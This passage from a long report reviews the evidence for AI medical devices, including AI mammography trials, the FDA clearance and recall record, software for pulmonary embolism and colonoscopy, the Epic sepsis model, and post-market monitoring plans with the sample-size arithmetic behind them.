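AI can also pick out women who need a different test. In the Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial, software scored mammograms that radiologists had read as negative. Researchers invited women with scores in the top 6.9% to join the trial and randomly assigned participants to have an MRI scan or not. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that the trial's main outcome was advanced breast cancer within 27 months, defined as an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres or a cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes.

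The results appeared in *The Lancet* at the start of December 2026. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among women who had the MRI scan. This is a much larger effect than any trial has found for AI as an aid to reading mammograms. However, most of the effect is due to MRI, since the researchers randomized the scan rather than the use of AI. The AI found a small group of women for whom an expensive scan was worthwhile, but the trial had no group chosen by other means, such as breast density.

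### Should American clinics adopt it now?

Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, argued in February 2026 that all mammograms should incorporate AI. He considers mammography the most rigorously studied use of AI in medicine. He cites a National Cancer Institute estimate that American radiologists miss about a fifth of cancers. These radiologists are in short supply and work without the second reader used in Europe. Topol adds that one could even call it unethical to enrol women in a trial whose control group goes without AI.

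He conceded that AI reading was available in the United States mainly from one chain of imaging centres, RadNet, which owns DeepHealth and charged women $40 for it. He also conceded that Transpara was the only product tested in MASAI, so others might do better or worse, and that no trial had shown better survival. He still thought it "not hard to connect the dots" from the results on interval cancers to better survival, but this is the weakest step in his argument because those results could be due to chance. He also wrote that none of the studies found a significant increase in recalls, but ASSURE, which he cited, did find one.

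Elmore, who now helps lead an American trial, replied that the Swedish results might not apply in the United States. Swedish programmes use two readers, recall very few women and mostly take two-dimensional images. American clinics normally use one reader, recall far more women and often use tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast. She added that American radiologists usually see the AI's output before they read the images, which could bias them, and that early studies of CAD had looked good too.

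Each of these differences affects a different part of the case for AI:

- The saving in work depends on having a second reader to remove. An American clinic that already uses one reader would save nothing by copying MASAI's rule. It could save time only by reading low-risk mammograms faster or not at all, which MASAI did not test.
- MASAI's radiologists recalled about 2% of women and ASSURE's about 11%. A radiologist who already recalls five times as many women may have fewer missed cancers for AI to find, and more unnecessary recalls for it to prevent. No Swedish trial can show whether AI would prevent them.
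- Tomosynthesis finds about 36% more cancers than two-dimensional images, by an estimate that Louis and colleagues cite. This could leave less for AI to add, although their own study found a gain with tomosynthesis.

A sound indirect argument still supports using AI in American clinics. If one reader with AI can match two readers, as MASAI suggests for most women, that reader should do better than one reader alone. CADET II supported the same inference about CAD, but American studies did not confirm it. MASAI is stronger evidence because reading with AI detected more cancers than double reading, and the researchers also counted interval cancers. It makes a benefit in American clinics likely, but does not show how large the benefit would be or how many extra recalls AI would cause.

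UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence* describes PRISM, a randomised trial led by UCLA and the University of California, Davis, which should show whether AI helps radiologists read mammograms more accurately and spares women unnecessary recalls. According to Topol, the trial will use Transpara and include about 400,000 women. UCLA Health reported in winter 2026 that Hannah Milch, one of the trial's leaders, gave the rapid adoption of CAD as a reason for doing it.

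Most American women cannot readily get AI reading at present, as Topol acknowledges, so PRISM deprives few women of it, which weakens his point about ethics. Elmore and Lee's proposal on payment offers a way to adopt AI while gathering evidence, because insurers could cover it now in clinics that report interval cancers and take part in comparisons. Medicare paid for CAD for 15 years without requiring either.

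### Trials still running in Europe

Topol also mentions a Norwegian trial of Transpara with 140,000 women. The largest trial is British. EDITH plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres and was due to enrol the first of them in May 2026, according to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), an entry in a public register of trials. The researchers will assign whole clinic days at random to one of three methods:

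1. Two human readers, as now.
2. One human reader, with AI in place of the second.
3. AI first, to send low-risk mammograms to one human reader and high-risk ones to two.

When readers disagree, a third expert or a panel will decide. Each centre will use one AI product, also chosen at random, and late in the trial the researchers will run the competing products on the same mammograms. This should help show whether results for one product apply to others, which neither MASAI nor PRAIM could show.

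The trial's main results will concern detection and recalls. The researchers will look for at least one additional cancer per 1,000 women and accept up to two additional recalls per 1,000. They plan to do this analysis before they have counted the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screens, three years apart in Britain. Health officials may therefore have to use evidence that cannot distinguish earlier diagnosis from overdiagnosis to decide whether to extend AI to the whole country or wait several more years.

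### Overdiagnosis and deaths

Later rounds of screening could show how much of the extra detection is overdiagnosis. In MASAI, radiologists found about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women with AI. If AI only led to earlier diagnosis of these cancers, the comparison group's total should catch up over the next few years as similar cancers are found there. Any gap that never closes is overdiagnosis. This test works only while the comparison group is screened without AI. If those women also have AI at their next screen, the totals will converge even if many of the extra cancers were harmless, because radiologists will then find the harmless ones in both groups.

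PRAIM's researchers plan to look at interval cancers and later screens after two to three years. They also note that the radiologists were still learning to use the software and might change their behaviour with experience. The increase in recalls with CAD seemed to shrink over time. With more accurate software, the greater risk may be that radiologists come to trust it too much, which would not be visible in a trial that ends after one round of screening.

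No trial has measured whether AI reduces deaths from breast cancer, and none of those under way is likely to. Suppose that two in every 1,000 screened women die of breast cancer within ten years, and that AI would prevent one in ten of those deaths. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 740,000 women in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, whereas EDITH will have about 220,000.

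## Evidence behind other AI medical devices, 2021–2026

Mammography is probably the best-studied use of AI in medicine, so its recent trials are a poor guide to the rest of the field. By 5 December 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI, about 78% of them in radiology. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of these devices to a registered prospective trial. Researchers had measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or hospital readmission for just three.

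### How the researchers counted

Abulibdeh and colleagues took their list of devices from the FDA's public database and a catalogue kept by the American College of Radiology. They then searched in three steps:

1. A program searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for the names of devices and manufacturers together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission".
2. Another program collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's web pages on 510(k) clearances, and reviewers checked the matches by hand.
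3. The researchers looked for published papers linked to those registration numbers.

Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. The main outcome in 28 trials was accuracy or another surrogate measure. Only nine trials had more than 500 participants. There were three trials in radiology, which had 1,059 devices.

The count of three is probably too low. The FDA's page on a device describes the application that led to clearance, so it would usually omit a trial that began later. University researchers may also describe the software without naming the product in their abstract. This method could easily miss a study like MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial. Even if the search had found MASAI, its main outcome, interval cancers, would probably have counted as a surrogate. The researchers who made the count also acknowledged that companies may hold unpublished studies and that they could not open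 every FDA summary.

But these gaps don't change the overall result much. Even if the search had missed nine out of every ten devices with patient-outcome trials, the true number would be about 30, or 2% of the total. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which relied on FDA documents, found randomised trials for six of 691 devices.

Many more AI devices meet a lower standard of evidence. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 505 of 903 devices had some kind of clinical performance study. Most AI devices have therefore had some clinical testing, but very few have been tested for whether patients do better. The count did not include devices without AI, so it does not show that AI devices are less well tested than others.

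### What the public documents disclose

When the FDA clears a device, it publishes a summary that hospitals can read even if they cannot find a trial. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, searched 1,105 of these summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six qualities, including robustness (whether the software copes with different equipment or poor data), fairness (whether it works equally well for different groups of patients) and usability (how clinicians work with it).

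The reported percentages exclude 586 summaries that contained no relevant evidence. Of the remaining 519, 58% had evidence on robustness, 26% on usability and 25% on fairness, and none covered all six qualities. Across all 1,105 summaries, 65% had no evidence on any of the six, and only about one in eight had evidence on usability.

Among the 519 summaries, the share with evidence on usability fell from 36% in 2021 to 16% in 2025. This figure matters most for a comparison with screening CAD, whose makers had measured the software's marks but not what radiologists would do with them. Companies may have tested usability as often as before and given the FDA evidence that its summaries left out. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the product could not see that evidence.

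### Product recalls

If weak evidence before release leads to faulty products, we would expect companies to recall those products more often, either correcting them or taking them off the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 950 AI devices, 60 of which had been involved in a total of 182 recalls.

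The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. Lee and colleagues suggested that the FDA could require prospective testing or issue clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data.

Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern at first. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After they adjusted for other differences, the gap was much smaller. For a typical radiology product with no reported safety problems, they estimated that the chance of recall in the first year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates were very uncertain.

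Hardware may explain much of the change. Companies had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of software-only products. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, and 27 of their 182 recalls concerned physical or biochemical hazards. A recall for overheating, for example, is not evidence about a device's algorithm. The link between missing validation and recalls is plausible, but weaker than it appears from the 2025 figure.

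Like incident reports, recalls also say little about benefit, since software can work exactly as designed without helping anyone.

### Pulmonary embolism: a clearance figure checked in hospitals

Aidoc's BriefCase flags CT scans that may show a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, so that a radiologist can read them sooner. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) compared BriefCase's performance at 17 facilities of one American health system with the results Aidoc had submitted for clearance.

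| | Test for clearance | 17 facilities, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 499 | 30,678 |
| Sensitivity | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| Specificity | 94.0% | 99.1% |

Radiologists reported a clot on 3,279 of the scans in the hospital study. The software missed about 430 of these and raised about 250 false alarms. At the error rates reported for its clearance, it would have missed about 170 and raised more than 1,600 false alarms.

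On the bell-curve model applied earlier to the 2007 CAD study, both pairs of figures correspond to an area under the ROC curve of about 0.99, so the fall in sensitivity doesn't mean the software had become worse at recognising clots. It behaved as though it had a stricter threshold, which could reflect a different software version or mix of patients. Elsewhere, Mansuri and colleagues give the specificity at clearance as 90.1%, which would make the hospital results look even better by comparison.

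However, the hospital figures are probably too favourable. The researchers used a language model to extract the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and the radiologists could see the software's flags. If both the radiologist and the software missed a clot, the study counted the scan as healthy. The researchers also excluded nearly a quarter of the scans because the image was poor or the report was inconclusive.

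Like screening CAD, the software did best on the cases where radiologists need the least help. It flagged 99% of the large clots that straddle the point where the main artery divides, but 73% of those in the smallest branches the study measured. But it raised far fewer false alarms than CAD. About 92% of its flags were correct, so radiologists have far less reason to get used to dismissing them.

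A second Aidoc program looks for clots on scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. It found 73.5% of them, compared with 89.7% in the test for clearance. It could still be more useful than the first program, because radiologists who are looking for something else can easily miss a clot. Mansuri and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists' sensitivity for such clots rose from 80.0% to 96.2% with AI. Their own study could not measure such a gain, or whether patients got treatment sooner or were less likely to die.

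### Colonoscopy: more polyps, and a possible loss of skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes small growths called polyps. Detection software marks possible polyps on the live video. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

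Unlike the first CAD companies, colonoscopy researchers have tested doctors and software together in many randomised trials. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* describes a Danish trial of 795 patients that was not fully randomised. Doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and 46.6% when they did not. In an Italian trial, the reported rates were 54% with AI and 40% without it.

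Unlike some other trials, *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* reports no significant gain in adenoma detection. Experienced doctors' detection rates were almost identical, at 44% with AI and 43% without. Doctors using AI did find more sessile serrated lesions, which are flat growths that are easy to miss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports that more recent studies of routine use have also cast doubt on the benefit.

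Most of the gain in the Italian trial came from polyps smaller than 9 millimetres. Few polyps of that size would ever become cancer, so the gain resembles the extra DCIS that radiologists found with CAD. Doctors who find more adenomas by examining the bowel more carefully may protect patients better than doctors whose detection rate rises because software points out tiny adenomas. Guideline panels have disagreed about whether doctors should use the software routinely. ACCEPT, a large ongoing study, should help show whether better detection leads to fewer cancers and deaths, according to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*.

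A Polish study published in 2025 raised a different concern, that doctors might get worse at working without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four centres, 795 from the three months before the centres introduced AI and 648 from the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

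The result is more worrying because the 19 doctors were experienced. But the study was not randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in trainees. Those who had learned with AI did better on later unaided examinations, though the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. Screening CAD offers no clear parallel, since the radiologists in Lehman's 2015 study who used it for only some mammograms still read well without it.

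If the Polish result is right, the value of the software depends on how often doctors use it. Suppose that AI raises the detection rate by 12.5 percentage points when it is on, as in the Danish trial, and that experience with it lowers the rate by six points when it is off. A centre would then need to use AI in about a third of its examinations to keep its overall detection rate from falling. If AI added only one point, as it did for the experienced doctors in the less favourable trial, the centre would need to use it in about 86%.

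Lost skill could also make a trial overstate the benefit of AI. Suppose doctors who are used to the software find adenomas in 28% of patients with it and 22% without it, but found them in 28% before they first used it. A randomised trial would correctly measure a gain of six percentage points, even though patients were no better off than before the software arrived. To detect the loss of skill, researchers would need a comparison group of doctors who had not used AI.

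### The Epic sepsis model: adoption without clearance

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from their records. The model had no FDA clearance, but more than half of American hospitals used it, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

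*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, was the first large independent test of Epic's sepsis model. It covered 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and produced alerts for 18% of all patients.

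The researchers disagreed with Epic partly over what counted as sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as a sign of risk. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert adds little. CAD's makers could similarly report high sensitivity by counting cancers that radiologists had found without help.

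Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). For the second row of the table, they set each model's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
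|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7 to 14% | 13 to 26% |

Version 2 did better at every site, but a hospital would still have to check four to eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's settings.

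The high areas under the curve also overstate how well the model works, because many of the patients were easy to classify. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 on 198,494 visits to hospitals in Massachusetts and the surrounding region without showing doctors the scores. The area was 0.89 by the definition of sepsis used to train the model. But 68% of these patients went home from the emergency department, and very few of those who went home had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the area was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the researchers used only scores from before doctors had ordered a lactate test, which they often order when they suspect sepsis.

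The result also depends on the unit of analysis. The areas in the table count each hospital visit once. When Wong and colleagues evaluated each of version 2's predictions separately over the whole hospital stay, the area fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. Nurses have to decide about each alert individually, so the lower figures are closer to what they experience. Many researchers still evaluate such models by patient, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

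By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, according to company figures in Wong and colleagues' study. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1, four years after the Michigan study and almost three years after Epic released a better model. Clinics had also kept using CAD after large studies found no benefit. But Epic responded to the criticism with a new version, and independent researchers confirmed that it was more accurate.

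It remains unclear whether the FDA should review such models. American law exempts software that supports doctors' decisions from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. According to CITI Program, a provider of research training, the FDA still lists time-critical sepsis alerts as devices. But Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* reports that the agency no longer treats "time-critical decision making" as automatically making software a device. A company could therefore argue that a sepsis score is exempt if it leaves enough of the decision to the doctor.

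### When a trial of patient outcomes is too much to ask

Abulibdeh and colleagues want companies to run trials of at least 2,000 people after clearance, measuring outcomes that matter to patients. Doing this for all 1,357 devices would take about 2.7 million participants, and many of the trials would still be too small to detect a realistic benefit. By a standard calculation, a trial with 1,000 people in each group could reliably detect a drop in the death rate from 5% only if it fell to about 2.6%, and hardly any software could be expected to reduce deaths that much.

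For many devices, a trial of patient outcomes would make little sense at any size. If software measures the volume of a heart chamber, researchers can compare its measurements with those of experts. If it only changes the order in which radiologists read scans, researchers can measure how long patients with urgent findings wait, and whether anyone else waits dangerously long. A small gain in speed may be worth having even if it can't be traced to a life saved. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not separate devices like these from ones that influence diagnosis or treatment, so their low count of outcome trials exaggerates the gap in evidence.

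A device can have more influence than its official purpose suggests. The makers of screening CAD could have argued that its role, pointing out overlooked areas, was too modest to need outcome data. Aidoc's program for suspected clots is a sorting tool, but radiologists in Mansuri's study could see its result while they read the scan. Mansuri and colleagues thought it implausible that a negative result would change the mind of a radiologist who had found a clot. That may be true of an obvious clot, but in the mammography experiments, readers were much less likely to recall women whose cancers the software had not marked.

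Two Swedish trials, MASAI and ScreenTrustMRI, measured more than accuracy by counting cancers that screening had missed or found late. ScreenTrustMRI found a clear benefit, though it came mainly from the MRI scans.

The evidence on hospital deaths is promising but does not come from randomised trials. At RWJBarnabas Health, an American hospital group, another Epic model automatically alerts a rapid response team when a patient seems to be getting worse. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports that fewer patients died after the alerts were introduced, and Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, puts the reduction at 18%. Other improvements in care could explain some of the reduction. But the system avoids one of CAD's main problems, because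 staff cannot simply overlook the alert.

ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* describes a British alert system that uses patients' records, though it does not explicitly call the system AI. Patients the system flagged had a 14% lower risk of dying in hospital and were 35% more likely to receive intravenous antibiotics within an hour. The faster treatment makes the lower risk of death more believable, since it is one way the alert could have saved lives.

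It is also much easier to test whether sepsis software reduces deaths than whether mammography software does. Hospitals know within days or weeks whether a patient with sepsis survived, and between 7% and 12% of the sepsis patients in Wong and colleagues' study died in hospital. To detect a fall in mortality from 10% to 8.5%, a trial would need about 5,800 patients with sepsis in each group, or more if it assigned whole wards or hospitals to use the software. The four health systems in that study recorded 7,401 cases of sepsis in periods of two to 18 months. A trial of this size would be quite feasible for a model used in hundreds of hospitals, unlike a trial of deaths from breast cancer.

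## What to measure after release, and how, 2024–2026

Few makers of medical AI have run trials that measure patient outcomes, and regulators now want to learn more by monitoring products in use. Most of the plans regulators announced in 2025 and 2026 would check whether software still works as well as it did on release. Computer-aided detection (CAD) for breast screening might have passed that check every year, because nobody had shown that it was getting worse. But women screened with CAD did not seem to do better than women screened without it, and only a comparison between the two groups could reveal that.

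### What regulators plan to watch

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for practical advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. The topics included devices that use generative AI, according to Malek's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Medical Device Network reported that the agency asked because companies test many AI devices mainly on past cases or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions.

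The FDA followed this on 18 August 2026 with a discussion paper on generative AI devices. No device on the American market yet used generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive, so the agency could think about monitoring before the first products arrived. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes three methods that the paper suggests for use after release:

- repeating benchmark tests at intervals
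- having clinicians review a sample of the device's outputs
- watching for a decline in performance, often called drift.

The FDA might accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for such monitoring. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed this, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to do it. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, from the FDA, is only a basis for discussion and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the document describes.

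Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists five methods, in order of rigour, for confirming before release that a device works in clinical conditions: tests on past cases, silent running in a clinic, staged patient interactions, judgement by clinicians, and prospective studies. Only a prospective study could show what happens to patients when clinicians act on the output, and not every device would need one.

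The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, warned that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. It wanted the FDA to match monitoring to risk and give examples of when silent running would be enough to support a review. It also asked the agency to count both patients sent for care they don't need and patients who need care but aren't sent. In screening, these errors are unnecessary recalls and missed cancers, and a monitoring plan that counts only one of them can make almost any software look good. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a telemedicine group asked the FDA to hold manufacturers accountable and let them agree on software changes in advance.

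A generative device can also change without its maker changing it, because many will run on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) that another company controls. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that makers may therefore have to monitor the foundation model as well as their own product.

The FDA has begun to fund monitoring by hiring ECRI, an American non-profit that evaluates health technology, to help develop a way of measuring AI devices in hospitals over time. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the work in November without giving a timetable or contract value (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026), and ECRI formally announced the contract on 3 December (ECRI, 2026). ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse about 12 months of data and publish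 the results on dashboards (Yesil, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, 2026). Twelve months would be too short for counting interval cancers, because researchers have to follow each woman for at least a year after her mammogram.

The FDA awarded a smaller contract, worth $1.29 million, to Cognita Imaging to test whether a panel of language models can grade AI-written radiology reports from a million examinations (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). This is very cheap, at about $1.30 an examination, but it measures the quality of the report and not what happens to the patient.

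In 2026, Britain and the European Union also shifted more of their oversight to AI systems already in use. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, expects more conditional authorisations, in which a regulator allows a product onto the market provided the company keeps monitoring it. He thinks patients could benefit, but only if someone funds and enforces the monitoring. According to Yesil, draft guidance in Britain would limit five AI tools for prostate cancer imaging to a two-year trial in the National Health Service instead of allowing full adoption.

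| Plan | What it would measure | Would it show whether patients do better? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA paper: repeated benchmarks | The software's answers to fixed tests | No |
| FDA paper: clinicians review samples | Errors that a clinician can recognise in the output | No |
| FDA paper: watching for drift | Change from the device's earlier performance | No |
| Cognita contract | Quality of AI-written reports | No |
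| ECRI contract | Performance in hospitals over time | Only with patient outcomes and a comparison group |
| British and EU conditional authorisation | Whatever the conditions require | Only if the conditions require it |
| British draft guidance on prostate tools | Results from two years of limited use | Possibly, if hospitals collect outcomes and have a comparison |

These plans are still worth having because software can fail at a hospital for reasons that no trial elsewhere would reveal, and drift monitoring may catch this early. But steady results on a dashboard are evidence only that nothing has changed, which can also be true of a device that never helped anyone.

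### Which measures deserve most weight

Measures that give quick results tend to be the least direct measures of what patients care about. The following mammography measures are ordered from the weakest evidence of benefit to the strongest.

| Measure | Time to a result | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software accuracy | Days, on stored images with known diagnoses | Low once experts have labelled the images | Leaves out what readers do with the output |
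| Agreement with the reader | Immediate | Very low, from software logs | Gives credit for repeating the reader's mistakes |
| Recalls and cancers detected | Days for recalls, months for detection | Low, mostly from clinic records | Extra cancers may be DCIS or otherwise harmless |
| Interval and advanced cancers | One to three years, plus delays in cancer records | Moderate to high | Small numbers, and differences in follow-up |
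| Deaths from breast cancer | Ten years or more | Very high | Treatment changes, and the software is obsolete by then |

**Software accuracy** is most useful for catching technical problems. Soliman (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested a freely available program that looks for small lung growths on CT scans. On 21 scans, it found 57 of 126 growths. When Soliman altered the images to imitate thicker, 5-millimetre slices, it found only 33. Imitating half the radiation dose made little difference (53 found). The experiment was small and simulated the changes, but it shows how a hospital could lose accuracy by changing its scanner settings. A hospital that logged slice thickness would notice the change the same day, before anyone had missed a tumour. Accuracy corresponds to *p* in the earlier formula for the radiologist and software together, so it can improve without changing their combined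 sensitivity.

**Agreement with the reader** can be a misleading measure, although the software can record it automatically. In the first example, the radiologist read 9,062 of the 10,000 mammograms as negative, so a program that never marked anything would agree with the radiologist on about 91% of them. Agreement can also rise because readers have started to follow the software.

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors at the Montreal Heart Institute approved 498 of the 638 AI results they rated, or 78%. But they rated only 14.9% of the results the software returned, so the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 12% to about 97%, depending on how they would have rated the rest. Kadoury and colleagues warn that doctors look more often at results that are flagged or that conflict with other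 evidence, so the ratings do not give a fair estimate of accuracy. The ratings are more useful as a list of faults to investigate. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 were for a missed finding that mattered clinically and 19 were for using the wrong images or the wrong side of the body.

**Recalls and detection** are the first measures that describe what happens to women. A clinic should count both, along with biopsies, because software can raise detection by prompting more recalls. It should also separate invasive cancers from DCIS and record the size and grade of tumours. In PRAIM, a single count of cancers detected would not have shown how much of the gain was DCIS. Even a rise in invasive cancers may be only the temporary first-year rise that Nishikawa described.

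**Interval and advanced cancers** are better evidence because finding harmless tumours does not reduce their number. The number of women affected matters, not the share of cancers. If a programme finds 500 cancers, 100 of them advanced, and AI adds 50 cases of DCIS but changes nothing else, the advanced share falls from 20% to 18% even though just as many women have advanced cancer.

In Freer and Ulissey's 2001 study of computer-aided detection (CAD), the share of detected cancers that were at an early stage rose from 73% to 78%. Radiologists found 30 early and 11 later-stage cancers before they saw CAD's marks, and 38 early and 11 later-stage cancers afterwards. The share rose because CAD added eight early cancers, but the study could not show whether this spared any woman a later-stage cancer.

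The best practical measure is probably the number of advanced cancers per 1,000 women screened, including both those radiologists find at a screen and those that appear between screens (interval cancers). Finding a tumour at a screen instead of between screens would not improve this number if the tumour was already advanced. Researchers have to follow the groups they compare for the same length of time, because a woman who waits three years for her next screen has more time to develop an interval cancer than one who waits a year.

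A change in deaths would be the most direct evidence, but no AI trial now under way is large enough to detect one. Treatment also keeps improving, which reduces the number of deaths that earlier detection can prevent. It makes more sense to track deaths in long-term registries than to delay every decision until the results are known.

### The arithmetic behind 750,000 mammograms

Fenton and colleagues wrote in 2007 that researchers would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD, to study its effect on sensitivity with high statistical power. A standard calculation shows what a study of that size could detect:

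1. Each group has 375,000 mammograms. Their study had about 5.5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, so each group would include about 2,050 cancers.
2. Suppose that radiologists find 80% of them. The standard error of the difference in sensitivity, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 2,050) = 0.0125, or 1.25 percentage points.
3. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. That multiple is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. The study could therefore detect a difference of about 3.5 points.

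This is almost exactly the 3.6-point rise that Fenton and colleagues observed but could not distinguish from chance. The seven clinics that adopted CAD had only 438 cancers before adopting it and 156 afterwards. That gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the study could reliably detect only changes of about ten points or more.

In general, the number of cancers needed in each group is

*n = 2s(1 − s) × (2.8 ÷ d)²*

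where *s* is the sensitivity and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. Halving *d* makes the study four times as large:

| Change in sensitivity | Cancers in each group | Mammograms in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points, roughly what the FDA announced in 1998 | 390 | 71,000 |
| 3.5 points | 2,050 | 375,000 |
| 2 points | 6,300 | 1.1 million |
| 1 point | 25,000 | 4.6 million |

A gain as large as the one the FDA announced was therefore quite easy to test. In 2004, Medicare paid for 71,000 CAD readings about every 12 days. If Medicare had asked clinics to send in their results and matched the results with cancer registries, researchers could have checked the claim years before 2015.

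The figure of 71,000 is much smaller than the 400,000 women per group calculated earlier for the same gain because sensitivity is measured only among women with cancer. The larger figure is for comparing the number of cancers found per 1,000 women, which also varies because one group may happen to include more women with cancer. To measure sensitivity, however, researchers have to find the cancers that radiologists missed, and some tumours stay hidden until the next screen, as Levman noted. A study of sensitivity should therefore include more cancers than the calculation requires and should report advanced cancers too.

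Detecting a change in recalls takes far fewer women than detecting a change in missed cancers. With 375,000 mammograms in each group and a recall rate of 10%, a study could detect a change as small as 0.2 percentage points. The first results about a new tool will therefore often show its effect on recalls clearly while its effect on missed cancers is still uncertain, as Fenton's 2007 results did. A regulator should expect this and decide in advance how long to wait for the evidence on missed cancers.

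### Choosing a study design

Even with enough women in the study, the comparison can be biased if the two groups differ for reasons unrelated to the software. Each of the following designs addresses a different bias, and a hospital can combine them.

#### Silent running

In silent running, also called shadow deployment, the software analyses real patients but nobody acts on its results:

1. The hospital runs the software on every suitable examination and hides the output.
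2. Clinicians make their decisions as usual.
3. Researchers compare the hidden output with the clinicians' decisions and, later, with the patients' diagnoses.

Silent running removes the bias that arises when software influences the diagnoses researchers use to judge it, as in the study of Aidoc's software for lung clots. It also exposes practical failures. Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the heart models in Kadoury's study failed on 92 of 607 jobs, always because the images did not include the type the model needed.

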